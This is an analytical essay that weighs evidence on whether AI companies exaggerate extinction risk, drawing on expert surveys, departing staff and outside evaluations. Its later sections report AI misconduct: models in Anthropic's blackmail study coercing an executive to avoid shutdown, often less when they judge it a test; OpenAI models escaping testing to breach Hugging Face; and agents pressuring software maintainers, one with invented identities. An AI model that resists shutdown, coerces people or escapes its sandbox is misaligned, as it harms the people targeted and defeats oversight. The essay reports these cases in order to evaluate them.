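Many of the best-known people who left complained that their company was less careful than the danger required. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start a nonprofit that works on alignment, and later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI arrives at about 50%. Jan Leike, who had led alignment work at OpenAI with Sutskever, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to shiny products. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter warning that AI companies know things about the risks of their systems that they have little obligation to share. Coxon goes further, claiming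 that senior people hide their fear from the press.

All of these people accuse companies of taking the danger too lightly or hiding it. If they are right, the companies are more like Exxon than like the publicists who worked for Kuwait. They could be wrong about the size of the danger, and several of them knew one another, so they are not entirely independent witnesses. But it would be odd for a company that manufactures fear to keep losing staff who say it takes the danger too lightly.

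Other people left with different complaints. Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She objected that managers wanted her to withdraw the paper or take her name off it. Suchir Balaji left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought it was breaking copyright law. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI on good terms in 2025, wrote that more people there worked on safety than outsiders might think. Most of them dealt with practical problems such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons, and fewer with AI that seeks power. His description suggests that extinction was not OpenAI's main daily concern. This doesn't contradict the company's public message, since by then Altman was mostly talking about benefits.

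If a former employee could show that the leaders privately dismiss the danger, the president, his advisers, rival companies, several rich investors and journalists would all welcome the evidence. By Boudry's reasoning, the lack of such a witness counts against a large deception inside the companies, and it counts for more with each year that passes.

This evidence counts for less than it would if every departing employee spoke freely. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated may take another job and never mention it, while someone who is terrified has a reason to speak publicly. Safety-minded companies also attract worried applicants, so they may employ few people who would notice an exaggeration. And until 2024, the promise that Kokotajlo refused to make to OpenAI would have silenced a sceptic as effectively as a worried employee. The company has since released most former employees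 from it.

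## Whether experts with no stake share the concern

People who leave AI companies formed their opinions there, or among friends who worked there. Most AI researchers have never worked for Anthropic or OpenAI. If those companies had invented the danger, we would expect these outsiders to dismiss it, but Alexander says experts with no tie to the big companies are just as concerned as the companies' own staff.

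To use this as evidence, a reader needs some way to judge experts without being one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson could reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He listed five things to look at:

- the arguments each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what qualified people think of them, including their degrees and posts
- their interests and biases
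- how often they have been right before

Laypeople have trouble judging experts by their arguments because they usually can't check the steps that matter most. But they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other never replies. Goldman takes this as a sign that the expert who answers knows more. He puts less trust in quick, polished replies, since a coached witness can give those too.

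Credentials don't help much with AI, because winners of the highest prize in computing disagree about the danger. Experts' interests are easier to check, and they can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. He worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, for example if researchers who compete for funding habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders. AI safety researchers could do this by exaggerating the danger, and other AI researchers by exaggerating the benefits of their systems.

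Goldman thinks past success may be the best guide to which experts to trust. Few people today can check a prediction that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something about the subject. Nobody has a record like that on superintelligence, though some people have made shorter-term forecasts about AI that we can now check.

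*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later paper by another philosopher, is more pessimistic and casts doubt on whether judging the experts will reliably give a layperson a better-justified opinion. That doubt may be justified when the question is whether AI will kill us, but it is much easier to find out whether experts believe that it might, because we can ask them.

### When agreement adds nothing

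Imagine a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers who agree with him give an outsider no more reason to believe him than he gave alone. Goldman proved this with likelihood ratios. Once we know that one expert accepts a claim, a second expert's agreement is worth

P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is true) ÷ P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is false)

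A follower agrees every time, whether the guru is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who agrees only 80% of the time, if that rate doesn't depend on whether the guru is right. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert would sometimes have caught the first one's mistake. The second expert might catch it by running a separate experiment, or by hearing the first one's reasons and seriously trying to refute them.

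The listener in the earlier example raised their estimate of serious risk from 10% to 18% on hearing one sincere expert's worry. If a second expert judges the question separately and equally well, and agrees, the estimate rises to 31%. If the second expert agrees but would do so 80% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when the first is wrong, the estimate rises only to 23%. If the second expert copies the first, the estimate stays at 18%.

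Statisticians have a formula for larger groups. Suppose *n* people each estimate something, all of them equally prone to error, and let *r* be the average correlation between their errors. Averaging their estimates cancels the mistakes that each person makes alone, but not the mistakes they share. If one person's estimate has variance *v*, which measures how far it tends to stray, the average has variance

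(v ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of *m* fully independent people has variance v ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people the group is worth, or its effective sample size:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

For the 1,580 people who answered the most recent survey Alexander cites, with a correlation of 0.05, this is 1,580 ÷ 79.95, or about 20.

| Average correlation between errors | Independent voices among 1,580 people |
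|---|---|
| 0 | 1,580 |
| 0.01 | 94 |
| 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 |

Asking more people would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.05, even a million researchers would count as only 20.

The 0.05 is an illustration, because nobody can measure the real correlation between researchers' errors about extinction without knowing the right answer. The formula also assumes that everyone is an equally good judge and that the listener takes a plain average. It concerns shared errors, not all agreement, since people who inspect the same bridge may all report a crack because it is there.

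Twenty independent opinions are still useful evidence. If 21 people each had a two-in-three chance of being right and judged separately, the majority would be wrong only about one time in 18.

### What researchers say when asked

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of a survey carried out in 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors from the leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. According to Alexander, most of the 1,580 were academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently powerless, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

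In October 2023, AI Impacts sent a larger survey to 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, which 1,321 people answered. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% when the question covered only the next 100 years. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

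In 2023, 68% of these researchers thought that good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. When the Pew Research Center surveyed about 1,000 American AI experts in late 2024, 56% expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

The oldest survey is the most useful for judging whether companies manufactured the concern, because it took place in 2016, when OpenAI was a few months old and ChatGPT was six years away. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers answered, and that the median researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. The researchers were not simply repeating a popular theory, since half thought the argument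 for an intelligence explosion was unlikely to be broadly correct, and only 29% thought it likely.

The median estimate stayed at about 5% between 2016 and 2023. If more than half of the researchers gave at least 10% in 2024, the median rose to at least 10%. But one version of the 2023 question already had a median of 10%, so the increase may be smaller than it looks.

A University College London (UCL) survey found less concern in the same year. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of the survey's 4,260 researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two roughly equal, and 9% saw more risks. The UCL team also asked them, in an open question, what worried them most about AI. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes sorting 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed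 by careless or inappropriate use, misinformation and lost jobs. Another 4% worried about keeping AI under control or in line with human values.

These results are compatible with the AI Impacts surveys, because a person can think extinction is possible and worry more about something else. But they make it harder to describe researchers as alarmed. Someone who truly believed there was a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying would probably not worry more about fake news. Perhaps many researchers think the danger is a long way off, or write "10%" to mean "I can't rule it out". Most of them seem to sincerely consider an AI catastrophe possible, but few seem to have made it their main concern.

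Opinion may have changed since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. They could want this for other reasons, such as concern about jobs or the concentration of power, so the result does not show how many of them fear extinction.

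### Outsiders compared with company staff

Testing Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" requires putting the same question to people inside and outside the industry, and a survey made up mostly of academics can't provide that comparison. The UCL team did ask both groups, and Karanam found that about the same share named existential risk in universities as in industry. This fits Alexander's claim, though the level of worry was low. It also counts against the idea that people in industry have a special reason to talk about doom. But "industry" includes everyone from Anthropic's researchers to people who build shopping recommendations, so the total could easily hide a difference at the leading labs.

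For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at a leading AI company, four had done so before, nine were in universities, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers that it would lead to explosive growth.

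This group is small and unusual. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and ten of them came through personal contacts, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. If the gap is real, it has two plausible explanations, and under either one the lab researchers would be sincere. One is that lab researchers see the newest systems first, and 17 of the 25 expected companies to keep their best research systems increasingly to themselves, so the academics may lack evidence that the labs have. The other is that people who spend every day in a company that expects superintelligence may come to expect it too.

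*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 petition, has 1,171 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It warns that AI development could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results, and asks the US government to help create ways of slowing it down. It does not mention extinction. The petition recorded only agreement, so unlike a survey, it doesn't show what share of employees agree.

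Several of Alexander's examples are also less independent than he suggests. Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon are former employees, so they can't show what people outside the industry think. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 but joined its board a month before Alexander's essay appeared in October 2026. Geoffrey Hinton worked at Google from 2013 until 2023, so he became worried while a large AI company was paying him. He is credible because Google had no obvious reason to want him worried, but he is closer to a former insider than to a detached professor.

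The evidence supports the claim that many researchers with no job at an AI company believe AI could end in catastrophe. This claim is weaker than Alexander's, but it is enough to refute the idea that only people with something to sell believe this.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Hinton's estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 10–20%, Bengio's as 20% and LeCun's as less than 0.01%.

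Hinton changed his mind in early 2023, after decades of assuming that brains were better than the programs he modelled on them. Thousands of copies of one AI system can each learn something different, then share all of it by exchanging the numbers that store it, whereas people can only pass on knowledge slowly, a sentence at a time. He concluded that digital intelligence might be the better kind, and that it could overtake ours in 5 to 20 years instead of the 30 to 50 he had expected. The only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother, and evolution had shaped mothers to respond to babies. He also thinks that gaining more control will be useful to an AI with almost any goal.

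Bengio is most concerned about agency, meaning a system's ability to pursue goals. In a 2023 essay on how rogue AI might arise, he wrote that somebody might deliberately give a powerful system a destructive goal, or that a system trained to earn rewards might learn to seize control of the rewards and stop people from taking them away. Making one system safe would not protect anyone from a careless or malicious person who has a different one. He therefore wants to build AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own, and in 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to try.

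LeCun thinks both men expect too much from current technology. He argues that language models learn mainly from text, so they have little grasp of the physical world and can't really reason or plan. He has often said that a house cat has more common sense. He thinks a system with human-level intelligence will need a different design, and that its engineers will be able to build in objectives and limits it can't ignore. He expects them to make it safe gradually, as engineers did with jet engines. Like Steven Pinker, he thinks the desire to dominate comes from evolution and has little to do with intelligence.

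LeCun disagrees with Hinton and Bengio about whether current methods lead to superintelligence, whether a capable system would resist control even if it wasn't built to seek power, and whether engineers would get the chance to learn from their mistakes. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face bears on two of these questions. Models descended from the ones LeCun dismissed carried out the attack, which is hard to do without planning. Engineers also hadn't managed to build in a limit that held. But people discovered the attack, survived it and could change the design, which is how LeCun expects safety to improve. Hinton and Bengio fear a system so capable that the first serious mistake can't be corrected.

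None of the three clearly comes out ahead on Goldman's tests. They have the same prize. Hinton and Bengio outnumber LeCun, but that is a poor reason to side with them, because they may not have reached their view independently. Both became much more worried in the first half of 2023, just after powerful new language models appeared. Each man also has a stake in the dispute. LeCun runs an AI company that is betting on a different design. Bengio was a university professor when he began to warn the public, but LawZero has since taken money from donors who fear AI, including the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn. Hinton has given up his salary from Google, but he has gained a large audience for his warnings.

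The disagreement between Hinton, Bengio and LeCun about AI risk is more informative because of their long association. LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory in Toronto in the 1980s, and Bengio worked with LeCun at Bell Labs in the 1990s. If belonging to a close circle were enough to determine a scientist's view of the risk, these three should agree.

### Who replies, and what the question suggests

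About 85% of the people who received the 2023 survey didn't answer it. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would exaggerate the worry. In an online discussion, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Christiano estimated how much this could matter. If researchers who saw at least a 10% chance of disaster were three times as likely to answer as everyone else, they would make up only about 20% of all researchers, even though they were 40% of respondents.

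The same correction would reduce the 2024 figure of "more than half" to a little over a quarter, which is still a lot of people. Nobody knows whether three is the right number. In the most extreme case, where every researcher who ignored the 2023 email thought the chance was below 10%, the 40% would fall to 6%.

Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked for this bias in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the full account of the 2023 survey, and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the groups they could compare, but it can't rule out that worried and unworried researchers responded at different rates, because nobody knows what the people who didn't reply think.

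A public event on AI existential risk at Harvard provides an example of self-selection. The organisers asked their audience nearly the same question, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average estimate before the event was 50.5%, three times the average among AI researchers. Conference authors who get an unexpected email are less self-selected than people who attend such an event, but they also choose whether to take part, as did the researchers in the UCL survey, which found less concern.

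Survey questions can also lead respondents toward an answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. It connects the survey to effective altruism, which is relevant because Grace once worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has worried about AI for years.

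In October 2025 Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that researchers had answered four versions of the question, and that the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other, so the result doesn't depend on one phrasing. But all four versions mention extinction or something like it, so they can't show what researchers would say without a prompt. In the UCL survey, about 3% of respondents brought up existential risk unprompted. A fair summary of expert opinion needs both surveys because they measure different things.

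Careless reporting can distort a survey's result even when the question is sound. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and skilled forecasters. In one round, the panel members predicted one another's future answers. On average they expected 23% of the panel to say, by 2030, that AI had come closest to a scenario of rapid progress. The institute first published this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after the blogger titotal and others objected. The two figures could be far apart, because if every member thought rapid progress slightly less likely than not, they might all expect almost nobody to report it.

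### Experts in what?

Researchers who publish at AI conferences know how to build and train models, but predicting extinction also requires judgements about politics, war, business and the behaviour of machines that nobody has built. Field found that many skilled machine-learning researchers knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. Asking them about extinction may be like asking engine designers about traffic deaths, because they understand an important part of the subject but not all of it.

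*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from universities, governments, companies and civil society. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI lab or a safety organisation, or at least three substantial pieces of research on AI governance and risk. They know the arguments better than most conference authors do. But many of them presumably chose this work because AI already worried them, so their views are somewhat less independent. No survey has found a large group of people who know the subject thoroughly and came to it by chance.

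Goldman calls someone an expert in the strong sense if they know many true answers to the main questions in a field. An expert in the weak sense knows the evidence and what other researchers think of it, but could still be wrong about the main questions. Many people are experts on AI catastrophe in the weak sense, but we can't yet identify any in the strong sense because the main questions have no agreed answers.

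Mizrahi goes further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, arguing that experts who make judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be right than novices and have much the same biases. This would be as good a reason to give little weight to LeCun's 0.01% as to Hinton's 10–20%, and it would leave a layperson with no expert to rely on for the claim that AI is safe.

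### Honest answers and shared mistakes

Surveys are better evidence about whether AI researchers are sincere than about whether AI is dangerous. All 1,580 replies count as evidence of what researchers believe, even if the researchers influenced one another, as long as those who replied resemble those who didn't. We need to discount the replies for shared mistakes only when we use them as evidence about AI. If the researchers all misjudge how machines acquire goals, another 10,000 replies would repeat the mistake and make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

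Nobody becomes famous or raises money by giving a number in a questionnaire, so the answers are more like private statements than press releases. They make it very hard to argue that people who express concern about AI catastrophe are generally pretending.

An accuser could reply that the professors are sincere but that companies and donors fooled them. The 2016 results are good evidence against the claim about companies, which had hardly begun to warn anyone by then. They are weaker evidence against the claim about donors, because Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence had been a bestseller two years earlier, and the survey itself showed researchers an argument about AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. But Bostrom and Russell published their reasons under their own names, and an expert who finds an argument convincing has not necessarily been deceived, even if the argument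 is bad.

A survey of experts can't show whether a particular executive is sincere, because a chief executive could exaggerate the fear of AI to sell shares even if every professor in the world sincerely shared it. Judging an executive's sincerity requires evidence about that executive, and a critic who knows the people involved can sometimes supply a little. In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, attacked it in Undark. He thought that the risk was low, that doomsaying was great marketing, and that the statement would draw attention away from present harms. But he knew many of the signatories, some as mentors and friends, and believed that most were genuinely worried.

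## Evidence that can be checked without trusting the companies

Ryan Calo could judge whether his friends were sincere, but most people don't know anyone at an AI company, and sincere people can be wrong about their own products. But outsiders can check some of the companies' claims. If the companies had invented the danger, independent testers should find much less danger than the companies describe.

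### How much trust each kind of evidence needs

In mid-2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its new code, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited these figures and that Anthropic had released them days after filing to sell shares. The figures may well be accurate, but readers have only Anthropic's word for them, and other kinds of evidence require less trust.

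| Evidence | What the public has to take on trust | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A company's assertion | Everything | Anthropic's figures on its own code |
| A company's published experiment | That the company reported its results fairly | The 2025 blackmail experiment |
| An outside replication | That the outsiders are competent and honest | A start-up showing other models the software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found |
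| An outside test with company access | That the tester is honest and the company hid nothing important | Tests by METR and the British government |
| An incident that another party confirms | That two parties with different interests are not both lying | The attack on Hugging Face |

The order can change in some cases. For example, an experiment anyone can rerun may need less trust than an outside test whose evidence the company has blacked out. Evidence that needs little trust can still be of little help in judging the risk of extinction.

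### The blackmail experiment

In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on 16 AI models, including its own and models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek. The researchers invented a company, gave each model a business goal and let it read and send email. The emails showed that an executive called Kyle Johnson was having an affair and that the model would be shut down at 5 p.m. that day. VentureBeat quotes a message Claude sent him, which ended, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

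The famous 96% blackmail rate is for Claude Opus 4 in one version of the story. Sluijs explains that the company there was abandoning the goal it had given the model and was also about to replace the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Johnson equally often. Fortune (2025) gives rates of 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers also tested each pressure separately to find out what caused the blackmail. Some runs had only the conflict over goals and others only the threat of replacement, and either one was enough to make many models misbehave. In control runs with neither, the models almost always behaved well.

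A reader could easily dismiss this research as a publicity stunt, because Anthropic wrote the story, invented the affair and left the model almost no other way to keep running. Willison noted that an earlier version of the test had already attracted a lot of media attention by the time Anthropic published the larger study. The YouTube video that succeeded once its title mentioned murder was also about this research.

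The experiment was staged, but that doesn't mean the results were fake. Anthropic published the code so that others could rerun it. Google, OpenAI and xAI had the skill to expose a fraud and a good reason to do so, because Anthropic was saying publicly that those companies' models would blackmail people.

Anthropic also stated the limits of its results. *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail* reports that the company did not consider the behaviour typical or likely in how people used AI at the time, and that the rates changed when the company altered the details. In a more extreme scenario, models could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Anthropic called that setup "extremely contrived".

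A contrived test, like a car crash test, shows what happens in a particular situation but not how often that situation arises. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Johnson in 96 of 100 runs, so its true rate in that exact scenario was probably between 90% and 98%. That figure doesn't measure how often it would blackmail someone in a real office, but it does show that the model's training hadn't made such behaviour impossible. Researchers can also use the test to compare models.

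In one version of the experiment, the team asked Claude whether it thought the situation was real, according to a researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. Claude blackmailed the executive 55% of the time when it concluded that the situation was real, but only 6.5% of the time when it concluded that it was a test. We would expect the opposite if the models had recognized the story as fictional and were playing the villain. The comparison isn't conclusive, because what a model writes about its beliefs may not explain what it does.

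In a follow-up, Anthropic (2026) looked for similar misbehaviour in newer models from six developers. It also cited a real case in which a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a popular piece of free software, rejected code from an AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. No AI company had arranged the dispute, though outsiders can't easily know what the agent's owner had told it to do.

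### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because it was a leap forward at both finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could repair their software first, and offered up to $100 million in free use.

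If the model was as capable as Anthropic said, a general release would have helped criminals. But the announcement also advertised a product, made it scarce and introduced it to large companies that might later pay for it. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes an observer who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and accused Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden". Even people who worry about AI had doubts. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for a careers group with roots in effective altruism, had made an alarming video about Mythos, but in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* he put the chance that people had exaggerated its abilities at 50/50.

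In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence. It treated finding a weakness and exploiting it as separate skills, since an attacker needs both.

Epoch found a real jump in exploiting weaknesses. It combined about fifteen sets of tests into one index, on which Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead. Some sceptics saw no difference between the two models because they looked at results from an early version of Mythos, or at tests so easy that both models got nearly full marks.

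The gain in finding weaknesses was much less clear. Compared with 2025, the number of serious flaws that twenty-one organisations reported rose 142% in April and 262% in May. But they were also spending far more on the search, partly because of Anthropic's free credits, and older models might have found the same flaws with the same budget. The start-up AISLE said some small, free models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised, but a flaw is easier to recognise once somebody has found it. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

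Anthropic therefore had good grounds for half of its claim and may have overstated the other half. The warning was good for business and substantially true. Epoch's review wasn't fully independent of Anthropic, because one of the four tests that contributed most to the jump was Anthropic's own.

### A government test

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Mythos in April. Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. But Quinn reports that AISI couldn't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

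AISI then built a harder test, called Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that building it took five months. A security firm helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no deliberate way in.

On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the network in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Luck is a poor explanation for 12 successes in a row, because a model with a 78% success rate would manage that only about one time in 20. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

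Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three reasons the test was still easier than a real attack: AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The result doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to rob a company.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks earlier, it gave the model its highest danger rating for hacking, "Critical". Someone who suspected that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger as advertising could now compare the rating with AISI's test, which OpenAI hadn't designed. AISI concluded that its results supported the rating.

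### When METR disagreed with Anthropic

Outside evaluators can also find that a company has understated a danger. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a private version, which the testing group METR read, was less definite. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and thought the true figure was probably lower, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

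METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public wording differs only slightly from its private wording, but in the same direction as Exxon's did. If Anthropic had wanted to frighten the public or excite investors, it could have rounded 1.97 up to two. A company that has promised to take more precautions above a threshold has a reason to report a number just below it.

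METR also made its own estimate after spending 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that by October the company was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate, and one of its main measures gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff thought AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. If METR is roughly right, the company's progress had sped up much less than those polls might suggest.

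Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That may be true, and Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep such information from competitors. Either way, the public has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

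METR had criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that catastrophe from misaligned models was unlikely for now, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

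### Are the evaluators independent?

METR's criticism is a good sign, but the group depends on the companies it assesses. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any of the text. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. During the 11-week assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment for the assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

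METR grew out of Paul Christiano's nonprofit, and he now sits on OpenAI's board. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. These people formed their views of AI in the same small community, so their agreement that it is dangerous is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be. METR would also gain influence if governments adopted Dario Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies.

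A week after Amodei's essay, a group that campaigns against online censorship attacked METR on political grounds. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes METR as Anthropic's favoured evaluator, objects that its chief executive has supported open borders, and notes that it works with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that gets more than half its money from the US government. The foundation sees a self-reinforcing system in which safety groups publicise alarming incidents, donors pay for journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear gives the evaluators more power. It also objects that some investors in AI companies support the groups that assess those companies.

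METR's best reply is that it told the public Anthropic's reports were inadequate and most of the company's evidence was hidden. An evaluator that existed to please Anthropic would hardly have done that. The objection about RAND is weak, because the federal government opposed AI regulation in 2026 and had no obvious wish to fund alarm. A chief executive's opinion about borders doesn't affect a calculation from benchmark scores. But METR's record doesn't address the complaint that evaluators gain power when people are afraid, since an evaluator with that incentive might also criticise a company for being too calm, as METR did. The best protection would be to let several evaluators with different backers and opinions see the same evidence.

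AISI is part of a government department and doesn't depend on donations, but it also relies on companies to let it test models before release. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it has signed partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. AISI once paid for research by Epoch AI, whose index of hacking ability used AISI's tests. Epoch has also had a conflict of interest because OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch's best-known mathematics test. In January 2025, Epoch admitted that it should have been more open about this funding. METR, AISI and Epoch are therefore not fully independent sources, although they are separate organizations and don't rely on exactly the same data.

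### The attack on Hugging Face

No evaluator was needed to discover the attack of July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had entered part of its systems, reached some internal datasets and stolen several credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI system carried out the whole attack, in more than 17,000 recorded events over a weekend. The company had found no sign that the intruder had changed the public models it hosts. It had reported the attack to the police and did not know whose AI was responsible.

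Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were behind the breach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

The order of these announcements makes a publicity stunt very unlikely. Hugging Face described the attack before it could have known that the story would make OpenAI's models look powerful. If the attack were fake, Hugging Face would have had to admit to a security failure and make a false report to the police for another company's benefit. It did recommend afterward that companies keep a capable AI model they can run themselves, which serves its interests because it hosts such models, but that is a poor reason to invent a break-in.

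Outsiders know less about what happened inside OpenAI. Hugging Face could see what the intruder did to its systems, but not what instructions the models had received or how they escaped their testing space. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later published a 23-page account to which OpenAI contributed, and that OpenAI promised more details after an internal review. Hugging Face's evidence of the attack is strong, but the claim that the models acted against OpenAI's wishes still depends partly on OpenAI's word.

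AISI later disclosed an incident of its own. During a routine hacking test, AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic confirmed that the model had invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test. AISI and Anthropic both reported the incident, though both had reason to wish it hadn't happened.

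### From break-ins to extinction

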